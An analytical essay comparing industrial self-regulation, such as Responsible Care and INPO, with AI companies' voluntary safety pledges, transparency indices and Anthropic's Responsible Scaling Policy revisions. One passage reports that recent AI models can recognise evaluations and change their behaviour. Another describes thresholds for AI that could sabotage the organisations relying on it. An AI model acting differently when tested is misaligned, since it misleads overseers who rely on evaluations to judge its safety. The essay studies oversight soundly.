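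A code can also attract the wrong members, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose membership costs $1 million a year and, by making a company look responsible, cuts its expected bill for lawsuits and protests by a tenth. A dirty company with an expected bill of $50 million saves $5 million by joining. A clean one with a bill of $5 million saves $500,000, less than the fee. Without enforcement, then, the dirty company joins and the clean one stays out. If the association made every member complete a $10 million clean-up or leave, a company that only wanted to look responsible would have no reason to join.

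A company may also try less hard after it joins, because membership protects it from some of the pressure to improve. Lenox (2003) argues in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that a code without monitoring and penalties is vulnerable to all these problems.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox could test this because the law has required larger American factories since 1987 to report their toxic chemical emissions to the EPA's public Toxic Release Inventory. They used its figures up to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. About 130 of these companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

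The researchers weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on how much of each chemical a plant could spill before it had to report an emergency. The limit was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit in that year. They compared each plant's actual emissions with this estimate to measure how dirty it was for its type. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

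Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, as the free-riding example would predict. Companies that polluted more than others of their type were also more likely to join, as were those in dirtier branches of the industry.

Members' scores then improved more slowly than non-members', though the difference was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in yearly improvement. Total emissions showed a similar pattern. After 1989, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it.

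But members differed from non-members before they joined, and their plants may have been harder to clean up. To allow for this, King and Lenox also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. This test was weak because it relied on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox therefore have little confidence in the finding that membership slowed improvement, and more confidence that it did not speed improvement up.

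Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found a better way to deal with the differences. A company joins Responsible Care as a whole, but each of its plants faces its own local pressures. In their example, regulators in New Jersey might press Dow to clean up a plant there, which makes joining more attractive to Dow. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant joins too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. The researchers used such outside reasons to predict membership, so they could separate the programme's effect from the effect of the kind of plant that tends to be in it.

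The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and finds that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline.

The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier version of the study found no difference in most of its tests and increases of 7% to 9% in a few. The method also assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants. If Dow's engineers took what they learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, the comparison would be less reliable. But neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average, nor did King and Lenox.

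### Where the code did seem to help

The same researchers found a large benefit when they looked at accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. A simpler method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Even that would have saved about $180 million a year.

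The difference between accidents and pollution probably reflects who is harmed. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant and kill its workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. A company therefore has its own reason to use competitors' advice on preventing explosions, and needs no penalty to make it do so.

Members were also willing to demand more of other companies. Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized chemical firms, all of which had begun to check the safety practices of their freight carriers. Some had stopped using distributors that did not meet their standards. Nash suggests that an industry finds it easier to regulate its suppliers and customers than its own members.

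### When a promise heads off a law

Codes such as Responsible Care can pay for themselves if legislators respond by not regulating. The chemical industry's association argued that self-regulation could reduce pollution at a lower cost than government rules, both for companies and for society. An industry's offer to regulate itself isn't necessarily a bad one just because the industry wants to avoid a law.

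Suppose a law would bring the public $100 million in benefits, but campaigners would have to spend $30 million to get it passed, leaving a net gain of $70 million. If companies offer a voluntary clean-up worth $75 million, campaigners do better by accepting it. Companies also do better if the clean-up costs them less than the law would. These gains are possible because neither side has to pay for a political fight.

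But how much companies offer depends on how strong the threat is. If getting the law passed would cost campaigners $90 million, companies need to offer only a little over $10 million. And the public benefits only if companies keep their promise. If the campaign disbands and companies then deliver a clean-up worth $20 million, the public ends up $50 million worse off than with the law. Voluntary action is therefore most likely to help when outsiders can see whether companies are keeping their promise, and can cheaply bring back the threat if they are not.

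Responsible Care did not prevent government regulation in the long run. In 1988 government rules covered 13% of the activities in the original programme, and by 2002 they covered 75%, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. The code may have delayed some of these rules or given legislators a model for them, but we can't tell which from the percentages.

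### Expelling members

Chemical distributors, which buy from manufacturers and sell to other businesses, adopted their own code in 1991 and enforced it much more strictly. Their trade association suspended several members that missed the first self-assessment deadline. In 1995 it expelled three for refusing to submit their environmental policies for outside review. It later required on-site inspections and expelled nine companies that refused them.

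The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check their distributors, and the distributors' contracts let manufacturers inspect them at will. A distributor that failed to satisfy the manufacturers risked losing its supplies. Many distributors were also tired of a separate inspection by each supplier and preferred a single one that every supplier would accept.

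But the inspectors checked only that a distributor had the right procedures, which left manufacturers unsure whether anyone followed them. So Dow, Shell and several others negotiated a further inspection for distributors of especially hazardous chemicals. It would examine, for example, how workers actually unloaded a truck. The association also kept secret the names of the companies it expelled, so the public could not use the information.

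Some evidence suggests that expelling members affects who joins. Lenox describes a comparison he and Nash made of four trade programmes, using data on more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one programme tended to attract dirtier companies, while another tended to attract cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members, and the others did not. With only four programmes, some other difference between them could explain the pattern, and the comparison does not show that expulsion made the remaining members cleaner.

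### Adding inspectors to Responsible Care

The chemical association eventually tightened its code. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes Terry Yosie, the programme's vice president, as saying that the programme had been "significantly changed" that year and that Lenox's research was being taken seriously. From 2005, members had to hire accredited outside auditors to certify their management systems, and had to renew the certificate every three years.

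In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King welcomes the outside checks and disciplinary system that the industry had introduced. He says his newer research suggested the reforms were working, as members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. He also reports that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern, though investors would welcome less concern whether or not the plants became cleaner.

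Later studies compared members' plants with others before and after certification became compulsory, and found no clear improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), which grew out of Vidovic and colleagues' draft, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

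The certificates may have made little difference because they confirmed that a company had a process for setting environmental goals and checking its progress, but didn't limit its emissions. A plant with high emissions could pass if its records were in order. Another possible reason is that the auditors depended on the companies that hired them.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. On the recommendation of a presidential panel, American nuclear operators then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams of its own staff and experts from other operators to inspect each plant. It gives the plant a numerical grade and keeps the grade and the inspection report confidential.

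Slides from a 2011 presentation at CSIS, a Washington think tank, list the consequences of a bad grade: INPO can take its complaints to the company's board, its pressure can lead to a change of executives or a shutdown, and its ratings affect the plant's insurance premiums and coverage. When some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority.

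INPO was also backed by the legal power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspections, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, whose *Hostages of Each Other* is the main history of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Even so, all operators have been members continuously, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

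Rees makes a persuasive case that INPO transformed safety at American reactors. But because every operator joined, researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they could in the chemical industry. It is also hard to separate INPO's effect from that of the NRC, which regulated the same plants throughout.

INPO is an awkward model for public disclosure because the public never sees its reports. The reports influence operators because other operators, insurers and, in the worst cases, the regulator can understand and act on them. Confidentiality probably encourages plant staff to be frank with inspectors, but the public must trust INPO and the NRC to act when a plant is unsafe.

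### What the stricter schemes had in common

INPO and the chemical distributors' scheme both had outsiders inspect each company, and both could put at risk something the company needed to stay in business. A distributor could lose its supplies, and a nuclear operator could lose affordable insurance or its licence. Leaving the scheme didn't remove the risk, because distributors still needed the manufacturers' supplies and the NRC still regulated nuclear operators. A chemical manufacturer that left Responsible Care could keep selling chemicals, and certification did not change that.

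King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent enough to judge a company fairly and knowledgeable enough to notice when it falls short. They add that becoming informed is difficult, since even their own study depended on emissions figures that the law required companies to publish. AI companies have mostly chosen which safety results to release, so an outsider would struggle to do a similar study of them.

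After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a version of INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). The commission also saw limits to the comparison. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that American reactors stood on only 66 sites and belonged to 26 utilities, which made it easier for operators to watch one another.

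There are even fewer leading AI companies, and a disaster at one would probably bring stricter rules for all of them, so they have a reason to care about each other's safety. But chemical companies had the same reason after Bhopal, and the dirtier ones that joined Responsible Care cleaned up no faster than their competitors outside it.

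## Have AI companies published what they pledged to publish?

Researchers checking whether AI companies have kept their promises have had to rely mostly on what the companies chose to publish, because they have nothing like the emissions figures that the chemical plants were required to report.

### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments. They pledged to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses), share information about risks with one another and with governments, and guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. They also pledged to reward outsiders who found flaws, mark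 AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. They promised to report each model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, along with their safety tests, the model's risks to society, and the results of adversarial testing. They could withhold tests of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

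In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine had already signed the White House commitments, and the others included Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and xAI. Their main promise was to publish a safety framework. They also agreed to explain what part outsiders such as governments played in assessing their models, and to be open about how they carried out the framework unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

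Neither document set a penalty for breaking a promise, and the White House created no system for monitoring what companies did. A year after the first pledges, several people told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that voluntary commitments were still a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. That argument holds only if someone can find out how well the prototypes worked.

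### Turning a pledge into a score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. The researchers searched documents that each of the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

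The public reporting commitment has seven indicators. OpenAI and Apple scored as follows.

| What the company promised to report | OpenAI | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Limitations | No: covered safety problems, but not the model's limitations in general | No: discussed a weakness of language models in general, not of its own |
| Appropriate uses | No: listed only prohibited uses | No evidence |
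| Inappropriate uses | Yes | No evidence |
| Safety tests | Yes | No: tested for harmful answers, but not for severe risks such as help with weapons |
| Risks to society | Yes | No evidence |
| Results of adversarial testing | Yes | No: described its methods, but not the results |
| Score | 5 of 7 (71%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |

OpenAI scored highest across the 30 indicators, with 25 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The average was 52%, according to the published version of Wang and colleagues' paper.

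The score weights every indicator equally, unlike Marquis and Toffel's measure, so a list of suitable uses earns as many points as a test of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Companies also earn points for publishing a test regardless of its quality.

The individual indicators are more informative than the totals. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only five published safety tests for severe risks, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. Amazon, Apple and Google described their adversarial testing without giving the results. Selective disclosure would produce this pattern, although some companies may have had few severe risks to test for.

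Model-weight security had the lowest average score, at 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. One of the 11 is Palantir, which Wang and colleagues did not consider a developer of frontier models. In their detailed tables, they instead give Palantir full marks by default, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Either way, most signatories had published nothing to show they were keeping this promise.

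Default points matter more for watermarking. Half the companies, including Anthropic, had no flagship model that produced audio or images, yet each received all four points for marking such content. Without those four indicators, Anthropic's score would fall from 80% to 77%.

### What a low score means

A company that keeps a promise but publishes no evidence gets the same score as one that breaks it. This is a serious limitation, because seven of the eight commitments included no promise to publish. For example, Google earned no point for detecting insider threats, though a company of its size very probably tries to detect them. Companies may have good reasons to keep their defences secret, but at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves.

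Companies also had different amounts of time to act on their pledges. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but both had more than 15 months, so the two-month difference can hardly explain the gap. The July group may already have been doing more of what it pledged. We cannot tell from the scores whether any company changed its behaviour because of the pledge.

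The pledges' vague wording made scoring harder, and the two researchers initially agreed on only 76% of the scores. The companies had committed "generally" to protecting children, so Meta earned that point for working with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. OpenAI received full marks for rewarding people who report flaws, although Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, had told Transformer that the company's scheme excluded problems with its models. He added that the pledge's wording arguably allowed even a scheme with many such exclusions.

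### Are companies becoming more open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI companies out of 100 since 2023 on what they disclose about their flagship models, from training data to how people use them. It measures openness in general, so a low score does not prove that a company broke a pledge. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports an average of about 41.

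Much of the change reflects how the researchers calculated the scores. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and companies disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the rise. In 2025 they rewrote the test, keeping only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adding 55 new ones and making some of the rest stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

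The 2025 edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged about 22. The nine companies carried over from 2024 averaged about 49. Adding the four newcomers therefore accounts for roughly half of the 17-point fall in the average score.

Still, some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

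IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, so a company can disclose a lot despite commercial pressure. But IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, and the company probably had fewer secrets to protect from rivals than a frontier company would.

In 2025, companies were still more likely to publish results about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help companies sell models, whereas risk results could expose companies to lawsuits.

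Companies disclosed more about weight security, with eight of the 13 describing measures against theft. Wan and colleagues credit the Index with prompting some of these disclosures. The improvement is hard to measure because Wang and colleagues studied a different set of companies and used three indicators where the Index has one. The two projects are also not fully independent, since Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both. But the eight include Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information, so this much disclosure is evidently compatible with security.

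### Late and missing system cards

On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free without publishing its safety tests. According to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini explained the missing model card on 3 April by calling the release "experimental". On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google appeared to have broken promises it made to the White House and at an international summit.

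Google then published a six-page card. The company told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". It said it would publish a more detailed technical report when it made the final version of the model family fully available. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the card's information on safety tests "meager".

In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", Fortune (2025) reported. They objected to the delay, the lack of detail about outside testing, and Google's refusal to confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had taken part. A spokesperson for DeepMind told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had tested Gemini 2.5. However, Google gave the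 institute the model only after releasing it to the public, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, a forum post that quotes TIME.

Google's defence has some basis in the wording of the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues found that none of them specified what would count as keeping it, so Google could argue that an experimental version did not yet need a report. But people using the model faced the same risks whatever Google called it. A report published after release also comes too late for anyone who wants to question the decision to release the model.

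The episode also shows that outsiders can quickly notice when a well-known company fails to publish an expected document. Google faced bad publicity and a letter from politicians, but neither pledge gave anyone the power to make it publish sooner.

Publishing nothing is a more serious failure than publishing late. xAI signed the Seoul commitments, but Stanford HAI reports that in the 2025 Index the company shared no information about its models' risks or what it was doing to reduce them. Neither xAI nor Mistral, another signatory, had disclosed risk thresholds, the levels at which a company would consider a model too dangerous to release or in need of extra safeguards.

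### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

Companies may publish everything required of them and still not give readers the information they need. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that require developers to describe their training data, chiefly California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act. It argues that policymakers commit three fallacies, each overlooking a gap between disclosure and its purpose.

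The "specification gap" is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it requires companies to disclose. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training data includes personal information. From that statement, people can learn something about the model, but not whether the data includes their own posts or medical records. They would need a way to submit a document and get a yes or no answer, which neither a summary nor a list of sources can provide.

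The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone can verify. A model can learn from a document without reproducing it, so outsiders can't reconstruct the training data by questioning the model. They can sometimes test whether a company used a dataset it listed, but showing that the list is complete is much harder because they have to guess what might be missing and test for it. Questioning the model also can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the workers who labelled it received the pay the company reported. Regulators may have to wait for those people to complain.

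The "impact gap" is the gap between compliance and any change in what developers do or what the public understands. A company can file an accurate summary without changing how it collects data. Shen and colleagues make a related criticism of the Transparency Index, which they say allows comparisons between companies but does not make clear what each data indicator is supposed to achieve. It is unclear, for instance, whom a company would protect by revealing the size of its dataset.

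These arguments concern training data, which companies have unusually strong reasons to hide while copyright owners are suing them. Safety tests may be easier to specify and check. But Shen and colleagues describe legal duties, and a voluntary pledge with vague wording and no regulator is likely to have wider gaps.

### How far the comparison with consumer labels holds

Unlike the AdChoices icon, system cards do not depend on ordinary people noticing them. Researchers, journalists, rival companies, officials and some business customers read them, and a few of these readers can alert everyone else. It took Fortune about two weeks to report that Gemini's card was missing. Comparisons with competitors may also pressure companies, as they seem to have pressured the factories Tomar studied.

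Public indifference may still weaken companies' incentives. In the 2025 Index, the four companies that sell models mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers, and 23 for the two that sell mainly to consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. The evidence is only suggestive because there are so few companies. Amazon, one of the four, scored 39, and another company declined to take part, saying that this kind of transparency did not suit a business-focused firm.

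Unverifiable claims are a bigger problem for AI disclosures than for food labels. A shopper could check the claim about Froot Loops by reading the box, but to repeat a company's safety test, an outsider needs the prompts and the code, and sometimes a version of the model without its safeguards. In the 2025 Index, only IBM published enough for others to reproduce its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a good result came from the model having already seen the questions. Outsiders can run their own tests on a released model, and more thorough ones if the company publishes the weights, but they cannot check what the company found before release or how well it guards the weights. When only the company can run a test, an expert is hardly more able than a novice to spot a false figure from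 it.

Rost (2026) also points out, in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, that recent AI models can recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. A company could therefore publish all its results in good faith and still give a false picture of how its model behaves in use. Disclosure would work better for the secret formula that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, because any statistician could assess it once it was published. More broadly, Rost hypothesises, based on one analyst's ratings of six cases, that disclosure helps less as systems outstrip their overseers. Even if that is right, outsiders would still need the results to work out where the tests had gone wrong.

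Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be worded precisely and suited to each company's role, and that companies report within about six months on what they did to meet each pledge. Anthropic keeps a web page that pairs its commitments with its actions. Such a page makes omissions much easier to find, but readers still have to take the company's word for anything they can't test.

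## Does a laboratory's safety framework bind it?

A company can keep a promise to publish a system card by publishing one. A safety framework is a bigger commitment, because the company also says what it will do if a future model turns out to be dangerous. That commitment is easy to keep until such a model exists. The company may then have to hold back a product that competitors are about to match.

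Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund that the research organisation GovAI published. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times and logged each change. In one revision it dropped its pause commitment, so the policy is a good test of whether a framework constrains the company that wrote it.

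### Who controls each part

A framework has five parts: a capability threshold, a way of testing whether a model has reached it, the safeguards that must then be in place, someone who decides, and a procedure for changing the rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives the company control of all five, with some internal checks.

The policy has thresholds for four dangers: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types, AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and automated research. Anthropic considers the last threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers it met if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress (two years' progress in one), plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate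 further. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81 (9 × 9).

Testing for this involves a lot of judgement. Until October 2024 the policy specified some evaluations in advance. Anthropic then began requiring a reasoned case that a model is far enough from the threshold, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It now says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will settle the matter. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's assessment, whereas anyone could check from the cereal box whether Froot Loops met the Smart Choices limits.

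The safeguards appear in two columns, one for Anthropic's own plans and one for what it thinks every frontier developer should do. At the automated research threshold, Anthropic thinks every developer should make a strong argument that even hackers backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model, and that the developer's own chief executive could not cause one by misusing it. Anthropic's own plans are more modest. It plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, carry out alignment assessments, improve its internal red-teaming and publish reports on all of these. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide safeguards unilaterally.

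Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The assessment needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

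The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each write their own thresholds and can amend their own frameworks. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a group of its own staff advises on safeguards, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and also leaves decisions to internal governance bodies.

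### The pause commitment before 2026

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new danger level before it had adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund report that, under a narrow exception, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

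The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

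Anthropic also eased some of the detailed rules. It admitted in its log of changes that in the policy's first year it had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of other tests, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, explaining that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence.

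In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which covers models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people getting round the model's safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of theft. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change the same month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards.

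Not every early revision loosened the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in March 2025 it added one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop weapons.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole document with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The main changes were as follows.

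| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, inadequate safeguards | Anthropic will not train or deploy it, subject to the footnote | Anthropic must delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Security against state-backed hackers | Anthropic's own commitment at a higher danger level | Recommendation to the industry |
| First threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | None at this level |
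| What that threshold triggers | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No equivalent duty |
| Overall risk | Reports on particular capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of dated, non-binding goals |
| Outside review of reports | Expert input into assessments | Published review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions |

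Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It kept the ASL-3 protections as a commitment that does not depend on other companies, but gave up the promise of stronger protections later.

The new policy's promises to delay models are in an appendix on competitors. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. It will make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

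Neither promise to delay applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the usual situation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). With gaps that short, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up.

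Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it spelled out that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. The latest version says Anthropic would "strongly consider" such a pause to make its models safer.

In May it redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 had covered models that could significantly help a well-supported team. The new threshold requires a more capable model, able to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. But it lowers the harm that the weapons must be able to cause from far beyond the scale of COVID-19 to that scale.

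The July revision required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in its public reports. But it also guaranteed access to the complete text to only 200 or more employees, rather than to everyone with regular clearance. Other staff still see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. The change weakens an internal check, because Anthropic had been relying on its staff to object if a public report left out something important.

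### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The careful company also becomes less able to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence the others. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

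This justifies carrying on only if the careful company's continued work does enough good to outweigh the risk it adds. Suppose the company adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless competitor adds 10. If the careful company pauses, the total falls from 12 to 10. Carrying on is better only if its research and example reduce the competitor's share by more than 2 points. They might, since other companies can copy a good safeguard. But the competitor may also move faster because it has a rival, and the policy includes no estimate of either effect.

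Anthropic (2026) gave several further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear signal to other companies and governments, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

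Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic expected, and some of the safeguards it had planned for were beyond any one company. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

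Williams and Freund also report an argument about incentives. If a company must pause when it declares that a model has reached a threshold, it has a strong reason not to declare it. A company that can admit to high risk without having to stop may be more candid. This is plausible, and it applies to any scheme in which a company grades itself. But it could also justify removing the consequences of almost any bad result. Having someone else decide whether a model has reached the threshold would address the same problem.

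### The critics and GovAI

Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative". A pause commitment makes releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to a company's reputation, and an actual pause would be a convincing warning. They doubt that a report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk but defends the release would have the same effect. They also note that many people had understood the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them, so some now trust its other commitments less.

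They came to see the change more favourably after studying it more closely, mainly because they think the roadmap and the Risk Reports make Anthropic more transparent. They welcome that the reports also cover models the company uses internally before any release. They worried less than others did about the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and partly because the footnote had always made the promise conditional. In their view, Anthropic had to either pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the footnote to escape it, or drop the promise and explain why, and they prefer the last option.

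Their argument is persuasive about honesty, but less so about the choice of default. Under the old policy Anthropic began with strict safeguards and needed a reason to relax them. Now it begins with weaker ones and adds more if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Most companies are unsure what their competitors are doing, and a company in that position will tend to keep the safeguards it started with. Williams and Freund themselves suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made whatever its competitors did, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

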